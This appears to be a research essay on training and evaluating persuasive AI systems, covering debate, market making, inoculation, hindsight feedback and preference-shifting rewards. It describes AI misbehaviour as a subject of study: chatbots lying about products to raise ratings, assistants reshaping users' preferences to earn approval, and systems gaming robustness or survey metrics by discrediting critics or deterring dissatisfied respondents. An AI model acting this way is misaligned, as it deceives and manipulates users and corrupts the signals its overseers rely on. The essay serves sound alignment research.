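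Counterarguments also move people who never saw the message. If a control group hears only the opponent and falls from 40 to 32, then people who saw the message end up 32 points higher than the control group, compared with 30 points before the opponent spoke. The message has lost none of its effect, even though the formula gives 0.8. The formula works well enough for comparing messages that face the same counterargument, but measuring a single message's effect requires the control group.

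Robustness to counterargument differs from persistence over time, which the Levers study measured by contacting participants again after a month. A belief can fade because a person forgets the reasons for it, even if nobody argues against it. It can also survive a rebuttal five minutes after the conversation and still fade within months. Follow-up surveys mix the two effects because nobody records which objections participants came across in the meantime. An evaluator could separate them by giving a counterargument to a random half of the participants at the follow-up.

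### Why a belief should survive opposition

In Plato's *Meno* (97a to 98a, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation), Socrates observes that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larisa guides travellers just as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why, then, anyone values knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which run away unless someone fastens them. He says true opinions are as useful as knowledge while they stay, but they don't stay long unless a person "makes them fast with causal reasoning".

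Plato's argument supports a narrower target than a high retained share, because he cares what holds the opinion in place. Party loyalty could hold it as firmly as reasoning does, and the retained share would not distinguish the two.

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill warns that beliefs without conviction behind them "give way before the slightest semblance of an argument". He adds that someone who holds a true opinion as a prejudice that no argument can shift doesn't know the truth either. By Mill's standard, then, a retained share of 1.0 against every possible objection would be a bad sign. He thinks people should hear objections from opponents who believe them and argue them as well as they can, not just from their own teachers with the refutations attached. He exempts mathematics, where there is nothing to say for the wrong side.

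The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson gave a more exact version of the idea in 1969. Roughly, they held that a person knows something when she has a justified true belief and no truth she is unaware of would defeat her justification. In their best-known example, a man sees Tom Grabit, whom he recognizes from his classes, steal a library book. He doesn't know that Tom's mother has said Tom was thousands of miles away and his twin brother was in the library. Hearing this would shake anyone's confidence, but the mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Lehrer and Paxson therefore conclude that the man knew Tom stole the book. His knowledge doesn't depend on whether he would have kept his belief after hearing a misleading report. Unlike the retained share, a training target based on this account would have to treat sound and misleading counterarguments differently.

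### Debate

Debate is a training scheme that rewards answers for surviving an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do:

1. Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.
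4. The winner earns a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

Suppose two agents are advising a judge on where to go on vacation, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after the objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

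Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent does best by answering honestly, because a false answer leaves a flaw for the opponent to find. In symbols, let $H(q,x,y)$ be 1 if the judge accepts an answer to question $q$ after hearing argument $x$ and reply $y$. The answer wins a two-step debate between perfect players if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

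which means that some argument for it convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. This is a demanding form of robustness, since the answer must survive every reply the opponent could make. Longer debates add further layers of argument and reply. Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, they let a judge with limited time settle questions far too big to check directly. For example, if one agent lies about how many prime numbers there are below a million, the opponent can ask for the count in each half of the range and point out the half where the lie is. After about 20 such steps, they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can check.

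The evidence that debate helps human judges is encouraging but modest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 68 people who judged factual claims about COVID-19, half of whom were skeptical of mainstream views on the subject. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

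*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen even if everyone had answered again at random. When the researchers asked about a related claim that the debate had not covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

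A debate can also reward style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a manipulative style. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed at least one AI model's verdict. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, and a live opponent who could respond to the manipulation might have reduced its effect. Even so, a persuasive system trained on verdicts like these would learn to use the manipulative style.

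### Market making

Debate tests an answer against one opponent. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed searching for the opinion that no further argument would change. He also trains two models, a predictor and an adversary:

1. The predictor forecasts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process.
2. The adversary writes the argument that will move this forecast the furthest, in either direction.
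3. The predictor makes a new forecast, and the two models repeat these steps until the forecasts stop changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives an answer, which the developer uses to train the predictor.

After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. The name comes from prediction markets, where traders bet on whether an event will happen. If traders could profit by changing an event's probability, a stable price would suggest that they couldn't change that probability much. In Hubinger's scheme, the event is the person's final opinion and the traders' actions are arguments. The adversary argues against whatever the current forecast is, whereas an operator's chatbot promotes a particular side.

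The adversary must also be myopic, meaning it optimizes only for the effect of its current argument. Otherwise it could release information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each one.

A commenter on the post doubted that training would produce the result Hubinger hopes for. Suppose there are 100 coins on a table and 62 show heads. Both models have access to all the coins, but the person can check only those the adversary points out, and she assumes that half of the rest are heads. If she has time to check ten coins and six are heads, she estimates $6 + 45 = 51$. The predictor is trained to forecast her answer, so it learns to output about 51 even though it has access to all the coins and the true number is 62.

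More time might not solve the problem. If the predictor gave the true number from the start and never changed it, the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary would do better to reveal coins at random and sometimes stay silent, because the predictor could not anticipate what the person would see, and its forecast would shift with each coin. The commenter suspected that the same would happen on most questions, since the adversary could say something to change a person's mind about nearly any answer, even a true one.

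Hubinger replied that an adversary acting this way is not myopic in his sense, because it takes into account how its habits affect the predictor's training. A myopic adversary would treat the current forecast as fixed and make the best argument against it. When the commenter asked how to train a myopic adversary, Hubinger suggested ordinary reinforcement learning along with tools for inspecting the model's internal reasoning, and admitted that nobody knows whether this would work.

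Little experimental work bears on the dispute. In a 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes showed that open models can play both roles, but had not yet implemented the training step in dispute. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as a potential alternative to debate.

Even if training worked as intended, a belief that no argument can change might still be false. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments could be more convincing than true ones, and says debate has the same weakness.

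### Making false beliefs robust

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire and his colleagues developed a way to protect beliefs from attack. They used beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants first read supporting arguments, and others read a few objections with refutations. Then everyone read an attack on the belief. The supporting arguments gave little protection, but participants who had read refuted objections kept much more of their belief, even when the attack used objections they hadn't seen. McGuire called this inoculation, because a weakened dose of the opposing case prepares people for the full version.

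Inoculation works whether or not the belief is true. One of the beliefs McGuire used was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy adults. Inoculation can take only a paragraph that raises two weak objections and dismisses them, though Mill thought people should not learn the other side's case this way. Because it is so short, a persuasive system rewarded for retained share would probably learn it quickly.

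In more recent trials, researchers have tried to inoculate people against manipulation in general rather than protect a particular belief. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that short videos about tactics such as false dilemmas and emotional language helped viewers recognize those tactics, including when the videos ran as advertisements on YouTube. But this skill is useful only if people can also tell when manipulation is absent. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed experiments with inoculation games and found that the games had mostly made players more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, and no better at telling true from false. The players seem to have learned general suspicion, which would count as a success if researchers measured only how well people resist misinformation.

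A message can also protect a belief by discrediting everyone who might argue against it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, whose members don't hear outside voices, from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust them. Outside evidence can break up a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because the leaders have predicted that outsiders will attack and each attack confirms the prediction.

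Discrediting a critic is so effective because it can stop his later objections from counting as evidence. Suppose the woman gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that the wind farm will lower bills, and then an economist says it won't. She thinks he would say this with a probability of 0.8 if the claim were false and 0.2 if it were true. Her odds therefore fall from 7 to 3 in favor to 7 to 12, which is a probability of 0.37. Now suppose an earlier message had convinced her that gas companies pay the economist to object regardless of the facts. She would then think him equally likely to object whether the claim was true or false, so she would stay at 0.7. She reasons correctly from a false belief, and more evidence from the same economist can't help her.

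A developer can't simply forbid criticism of sources, because some of it is true. Tobacco companies paid scientists to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and people who knew this were better off. But learning that a scientist was paid in this way is a reason to stop taking that scientist's word for things, not to ignore data that anyone can check.

### Rewarding people for yielding when they should

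The natural repair is to test each message against both sound and unsound counterarguments, and reward it when recipients yield to the sound ones and hold firm against the others. This is selective robustness. Suppose two messages both raise the woman's belief from 40 to 70. One presents evidence and the other discredits critics. The evaluator then tests each message against a weak rebuttal and a decisive one, using separate groups of people like her:

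| Message | Retained against weak rebuttal | Retained against decisive rebuttal | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents evidence | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Discredits critics | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

After the decisive rebuttal, belief falls to 46 in the group that saw the evidence but only to 68.5 in the group that learned to distrust critics. Rewarding average robustness would favor the message that discredits critics, while rewarding the difference would favor the one that presents evidence.

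Most real counterarguments are somewhere between worthless and decisive. A developer could handle these by having a grader decide what share $w_j$ of the belief change ought to survive each counterargument $j$, and penalizing the distance from the share $R_j$ that does survive:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(R_j - w_j)^2.$$

With $w = 1$ for the weak rebuttal and $w = 0$ for the decisive one, the message with evidence has a penalty of 0.03 and the message that discredits critics has a penalty of 0.45.

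Rahman and colleagues' results show that researchers can measure something close to this in people. When the single adviser disagreed with a participant's first answer, participants gave up wrong answers in 74.7% of sessions and right answers in 50.7%. They were telling good counterarguments from bad ones, but not very well. Debate helped the participants who held mainstream views. The rates below follow from the paper's figures:

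| Help for participants with mainstream views | Gave up a right answer (%) | Gave up a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 36 | 42 |
| Debate | 13 | 43 |

Debate made these participants much less likely to abandon right answers while leaving them just as willing to correct wrong ones. Accuracy alone would not have shown where the improvement came from. The two kinds of help did not produce significantly different patterns among skeptical participants.

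A system could still game selective robustness by convincing people of a false claim that one decisive fact would refute. Recipients would keep believing the claim after weak rebuttals and drop it on hearing that fact, so the system would earn a nearly perfect score. Outside the experiment, however, most recipients would never hear the fact. Evaluators therefore also need to measure belief accuracy at the end of the conversation, before any rebuttal.

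Recipients might also learn to respond to the wrong features of a counterargument. If the sound counterarguments in the test usually cite official statistics and the unsound ones don't, a message can score well by teaching people to trust any argument that cites statistics. To prevent this, the evaluator should write counterarguments in pairs that match in length, tone and source and differ only in whether the reasoning is sound.

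### Training a model to resist and to accept persuasion

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user merely asks whether they are sure. Training them only to resist persuasion could make them reject valid corrections too, so Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to resist misleading persuasion and to accept persuasion that corrects their errors.

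The researchers had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies. When its role was to persuade, the alternatives appealed to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and when it was the listener, one reply accepted the other model's answer and another resisted it. Each reply started a new branch of the conversation, and its score was

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y'),$$

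where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that follow it directly. The score therefore counts right answers later in the conversation as well. One question asked for the only singer to record three James Bond themes, who is Shirley Bassey. If one model suggests Paul McCartney, a reply that disagrees scores well because it leads back to Bassey. If the suggestion is Bassey and the listener had said McCartney, agreeing scores well.

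Training then taught models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair, using a balanced mix of examples in which the listener should resist persuasion and examples in which it should accept it. After this training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model adopted misinformation at a rate 38 percentage points lower than before, and it no longer changed its answer when asked if it was sure. Training only on examples of resistance also helped on those two tests, but it made models reject good corrections too. On a test that mixed good and bad persuasion, balanced training raised the average accuracy of three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

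Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the trained model change its answer. It switched when it assigned a high probability to the other answer and a low probability to its own, and how confident the other speaker sounded mattered much less. A good listener should behave this way, but a model that initially assigns a high probability to a false answer will adopt it for the same reason.

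A developer has much less control over a human listener than the researchers had over the model, because they could adjust its parameters directly and a persuasive system can change a person's habits only through what it tells her. Nobody has shown that a chatbot trained this way leaves people more selective. But the failure of resistance-only training matches the reanalysis of the inoculation games, and suggests that any reward for holding firm needs an equal reward for giving way.

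### Who grades the counterarguments

In the trivia experiment, a list of reference answers determined which persuasion was good. For political arguments, someone has to decide which counterarguments are sound. An operator could rig these decisions as easily as an answer key by labelling every argument against its position unsound, and could still truthfully tell the public that it trains its system to help people resist bad arguments. With those labels, the reward becomes the average retained share, so the message that discredits critics scores 0.95 and the one with evidence scores 0.525.

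Grading an argument is sometimes easier than deciding who is right. A supporter and an opponent of the wind farm may never agree on whether to build it, but both can see that an objection misquotes a study or describes a different kind of turbine. A developer could collect counterarguments from real opponents, as Mill would want, and use only those that graders from both sides judge the same way. This would work best on the clearest cases, since graders would often disagree about how much a real but limited drawback, such as noise at the nearest houses, should lower someone's support, depending on how much they care about noise.

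Training would also have to rely mostly on AI graders, which may have fixed opinions. Carro and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, judge debates after instructing it to hold either a correct or a mistaken general view of each topic. The judges with mistaken views were right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also given mistaken views, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions made these opinions unusually hard to change, but because the two models differed, a developer would have to test a particular grader before relying on it.

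The task also gets harder as persuasive systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with other methods of supervising AI. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. A grader who can't see the flaw in a counterargument will mark it as sound, and the system will then earn reward when recipients accept it.

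## Approval on reflection as the target

Reflective endorsement is the recipient's informed approval, given afterwards, of how a message influenced her. Using it as the target lets the recipient decide what counts as a good result, unlike answer keys, transfer tests and graded counterarguments, which leave that decision to someone else.

To measure approval on reflection, a developer has to decide when to ask the user, what to tell them first and what to ask them to judge. Take the woman whose support for wind farms rose from 40 to 55. Minutes after the conversation, she has little to go on except how it felt. A month later, she may have discussed wind farms with neighbours or forgotten the conversation. The developer could tell her nothing new, or could tell her what has happened since, what opponents say, and that the system chose each reply from 12 drafts because a model predicted it would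 change her opinion the most. The developer could then ask her to judge her new opinion or how the system brought her to it.

Her answer may well depend on these choices. She might like the conversation on the day but like it less once she hears that the system didn't mention the noise from the wind farm. She might also be annoyed to learn how the system picked its replies, even if she still thinks the wind farm is a good idea.

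Satisfaction is easier to measure than approval on reflection, since it takes only a rating at the end of a chat, but that rating mostly reflects how the chat felt. In the conspiracy experiments, people gave higher ratings to the AI that misled them. Consent also differs from approval on reflection, because people give it before they know what the influence will involve. A man who asks an app to talk him out of smoking has consented, but he may still resent the app if it scared him with invented statistics. The patients in Plato's *Gorgias* never agreed to let an orator persuade them, but some were probably grateful later.

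### Approving of one's own attitudes

The idea that approval can make an attitude someone's own owes much to a 1971 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to act on that craving. If he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt says, he acts against his own will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Frankfurt was explaining free will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, or self-government.

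Frankfurt's account covers only how a person's present attitudes fit together, and a persuader could have produced all of them. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to gamble and to be proud of being a gambler. His attitudes now fit together, but the chatbot produced both of them.

John Christman answers by looking at how the attitude arose. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions from 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of inhibiting factors and self-deception.

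A later essay by Christman, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, turns this into a test of whether a person would disavow an attitude if she learned how she came to hold it. An evaluator could almost put that question in a survey. Christman imagines a woman who is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would reject her devotion on learning this, it was not autonomous. The test doesn't require wholehearted enthusiasm, only that she would not feel alienated from the attitude, which means wanting to be rid of it and resisting its effects.

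Christman's test applies to an attitude in light of its history, not to the history itself. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) gives the example of loving to play the piano while hating the techniques of the crotchety old teacher who taught him. The skill passes his test but fails the stricter test of reflective endorsement, because the pupil does not approve of how his teacher influenced him. An evaluator should therefore ask two questions: "Do you want to keep this opinion?" and "Do you mind how you came to hold it?" A single question about approval would not distinguish the piano player, who keeps the result but dislikes the method, from people who are content with both.

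### "As judged by themselves"

Policy-makers have used a similar standard for years. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended steering people's choices without removing any options, for example by putting fruit where diners see it first. They wrote that such nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden's main criticism of this claim is that the book switches between two readings of the phrase and would be less persuasive if it kept to either one (Sugden 2017).

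On the narrow reading, nudges help people do what they already want to do, such as keep to a diet. Sugden thinks such self-control problems are fairly rare, according to the blog outline *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019). He objects that the broad reading lets nudgers put their own wishes ahead of people's preferences.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replied by separating three kinds of case. Some people have clear preferences and need only help in acting on them, like a traveller who needs a signpost. Others struggle with self-control. In the remaining cases, people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself shapes their later preferences. Jason Collins quotes Sunstein's example in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (2018). Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap, basic health plan, likes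 it and has no interest in switching. If the default had been a different plan, she would have been just as content with that one. Sunstein accepts that in such cases the standard doesn't single out one nudge without further work.

*Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) outlines Sugden's reply that preferences that depend on the context cannot be used to choose the context. Mary is content with each plan, so her contentment gives no reason to choose one default over the other.

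Suppose one chatbot argues for a wind farm and another argues against it, and 80% of the people who talk to each one later say they are glad they did. Those figures give a developer no basis for choosing between the chatbots. The developer can still use approval to rule out methods that people resent, so it is more useful for choosing how a system argues than what it argues for.

### Feedback after the outcome

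One way to make approval better informed is to wait until people have seen what came of a conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this idea, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to harmful ones would be unethical, so the method simulates them. In their main example, a shopping chatbot learns as follows:

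1. A simulated customer asks about three products. The chatbot can see every feature, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts consequences, simulates what the customer finds out later, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution she needed.
4. An evaluator looks at two such conversations together with their outcomes and picks the better one.
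5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to reply as it did in the preferred conversation.

Ordinary feedback skips the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how things will turn out. Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two values. Let $U(s)$ be how well things go for the customer if the true situation is $s$. Let $b$ be her belief about the situation after the conversation, and $P$ the world model's forecast. Then

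$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

The chatbot's words can change $b$, but not $P$ if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. None of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, and she buys it while 90% sure that it will suit her, the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie over the truth, and training on hindsight does the opposite.

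Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters as both evaluator and world model in their main experiments, so the approval used in training was simulated. During training with immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell below zero, but both rose with hindsight feedback.

They then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific, using 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 10 used one trained with hindsight. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked about features or prices, and read replies the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it, which gave the regret rate. Everyone then rated the service again.

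| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. By this measure, one chatbot left its average customer worse off than buying nothing. A developer who relied on the immediate ratings would have missed this because they were practically equal, but the hindsight ratings made the difference obvious.

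They would not reveal every kind of bad advice, though. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that wrongly said no television was suitable would not have been penalized. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement but not whether a cheaper one would have too. A system trained on this kind of approval might learn to discourage purchases when it is unsure, or to recommend expensive products that work.

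### From televisions to votes

The television buyer gets a clear answer to a factual question, but a persuaded voter may never get one. If the village builds the wind farm and bills fall by 4%, nobody can observe what the bills would have been without it. The result may also take five years, and one vote almost never decides the matter, so the voter may experience no consequence of having changed her mind.

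A world model could simulate both futures for her, and the chatbot would still have no incentive to distort the forecast. But its operator would, because a forecast of falling bills makes people glad that a chatbot persuaded them to support the wind farm. An operator who picks the world model has the same power as one who writes the answer key. The researchers could check shopping forecasts against a table of product features, but no such table exists for the effects of an energy policy.

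Knowing an outcome can also mislead people, even when their information is accurate. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse reasoned when the patient died than when the patient lived. A voter might likewise condemn a fair conversation because gas prices collapsed, or forgive a dishonest one because the wind farm turned out well. Showing her a range of simulated outcomes with their probabilities would make her approval depend less on luck, but she would then have to judge a forecast, which hindsight was supposed to make unnecessary.

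The shoppers also never had to judge how the chatbot worked. They learned a fact about a product, and their second rating largely reflected whether the chatbot had told the truth about it. The study is good evidence that people penalize bad advice once they discover it, but it doesn't show whether they would approve of how a system influenced them.

### Influence that changes the standard

Approval is a poor check on a system that can change what people approve of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health raises that satisfaction more than nagging her about vegetables does, so the assistant encourages her unhealthy habits. Alice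 ends up truly satisfied and endorses the influence, though it would have horrified her at the start.

Their second example comes with numbers. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. The original Bob scores each exposure at −100, but Bob the believer scores it at +100. Three exposures in a row then look like this:

| Whose standard counts | First | Second | Third | Total |
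|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's original standard | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's standard at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob's standard at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

If leaving him alone counts as zero, only the original standard protects him. Asking at the end is worst, because the first exposure converts him and he then approves of it. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "carte blanche" for influence. They think ordinary training on human ratings resembles it, because people rate a reply after reading it, when flattery or an air of authority may already have affected their judgment.

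Using the original standard has its own problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He will hate being a poet if his assistant pushes him to become one, but an assistant that followed his original ambition would keep pushing. A fixed standard also prevents people from growing. A therapy chatbot that served only a client's first preferences would reinforce any unhealthy habits of thought the client already had.

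No formula can settle which standard should count, because the same numbers can fit very different cases. If the conspiracy theories were violin lessons, Bob could be a child who hates practising at first and is later glad that his parents insisted. Most people would side with the later Bob about the violin, but with the earlier Bob about the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious requires "unambiguous desirability". A system's behaviour $\pi$ has to be at least as good as doing nothing by every standard $\theta$ the person could come to hold:

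$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

For persuasion, a developer could approximate this by asking both the recipients, after the conversation, and people who started with the same opinions but only read the transcript. The system earns its reward only if both groups approve. This would catch a chatbot that persuades people to accept its methods as well as its cause. It would also block some good influence, since many people who believe in a conspiracy theory would object to a conversation that talked someone like them out of it. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone satisfies the condition.

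### What chatbot users approve of

Evidence from ordinary chatbot use suggests that approval reveals some harms much better than others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to make value judgments that don't reflect their values, or leads them to act against those values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking the economy above nature, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

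Among 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms were rated thumbs up more often than average. Users also tended to ask for this kind of influence. For example, when Claude judged someone's partner or boss, the user had nearly always asked it to.

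Among conversations with signs that harm had occurred, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still received more approval than average, but those with signs of distorted value judgments or actions received much less. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret, although some had lost money or ended relationships.

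The likely reason is that people often see the results of an action, as they do after buying a television but rarely do after casting a vote. Someone whose former partner blocks him after a message has seen the result, like a customer whose television lacks the right resolution. But someone who now believes that the police are stalking him reads each new event as confirmation. If this explanation is right, asking people later will expose bad advice about actions much more reliably than it exposes false beliefs, which are what a dishonest persuader mostly produces.

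The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the method partly built in a gap in approval between the two groups. The researchers could often recognize a harmful action only because the user expressed regret, and a false belief only because the user welcomed it with a comment such as "you've opened my eyes". Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less disempowering reply to the same request.

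A reward model need not copy its users' tastes exactly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts with an AI's help and sampled up to 32 replies to each. They selected the best reply using a standard Anthropic preference model, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, though the AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. The result suggests that a general preference for honesty and helpfulness is not enough to select against disempowering replies, and that a developer would have to reward their absence directly.

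### Rationalizing, forgetting and dropping out

People are also good at finding reasons for opinions they never chose. In a 2012 experiment, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave people a questionnaire about moral and political principles, then secretly reversed some of the statements they had answered. Most participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. A recipient who explains at length why she is glad to have changed her mind may be doing the same. Her explanation shows that she can defend the opinion, but she might still not have reached it in a way she approves of.

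Christman acknowledges that reflection can mislead people about their own feelings. His example is Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, in which Jude is in love with his cousin while still married to someone else. On reflection, Jude tells himself that he feels only a relative's friendly concern, but his jealousy is a better guide to the truth. Asking people to reflect can also change the attitude being measured. Christman imagines someone announcing at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her marriage. The announcement may shake the marriage even if she has decided to stay. A survey that invites people to reconsider an opinion could likewise make them doubt one they had good reason to hold.

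If a developer waits longer before asking people whether they approve, they will have more information, but fewer of them will answer. Suppose 1,000 people talk with a system, and 600 of them would approve a month later. If 60% of those 600 answer the follow-up survey but only 30% of the other 400 do, the developer receives 360 approvals and 120 disapprovals, and records 75% approval instead of 60%. From the survey alone, the developer could conclude only that true approval is between 36%, if everyone who didn't answer disapproved, and 88%, if they all approved, which is too wide a range for comparing two similar systems.

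A system trained on such surveys could raise its score, even without planning to, by making dissatisfied people less likely to answer. If conversations that leave people embarrassed or bored also stop dissatisfied people from answering, training will favor those conversations. Dividing the number of approvals by the number of people who took part, which gives 36% here, removes this benefit. The system then also loses reward when people don't answer because they are busy, but such people should be about equally common whichever system the developer tests.

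Forgetting creates a similar problem, because a person who barely remembers a conversation has little to object to. The evaluator should show her the transcript before asking whether she minds how the conversation influenced her.

### Telling people how the message was chosen

Christman's test depends on people learning how their attitudes arose, so the most informative version of approval includes disclosure. The evaluator tells recipients that they saw whichever draft the reward model expected to move them furthest. Suppose two systems get these results, with separate random groups in each column so that nobody has to reverse an earlier answer:

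| System | Approve without disclosure (%) | Approve with disclosure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the evidence | 70 | 66 |
| Flatters the recipient | 82 | 41 |

Disclosure would shift training on approval from favoring flattery to favoring explanation. The 41-point drop suggests that the flattery pleased people only while they didn't know why they were hearing it. Passing this test may not answer the process objection, but recipients would at least be judging the practice that critics object to.

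Some people dislike any mention of an algorithm, so their reaction is weak evidence about the particular message. To allow for this, the evaluator needs another group that receives drafts picked at random and learns that a computer picked them at random. If approval falls by 4 points in that group and by 41 among people who received drafts the system selected for their effect, most of the 41 points must come from how the drafts were selected or from their content.

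An operator could use wording to make the selection procedure sound milder. "We chose the reply most likely to be useful to you" and "we chose the reply most likely to change your mind" might describe the same procedure. The rejected drafts would be harder to disguise. If three of the eleven drafts the system rejected mentioned the noise from the turbines, and the one it sent did not, the recipient can see what selection removed.

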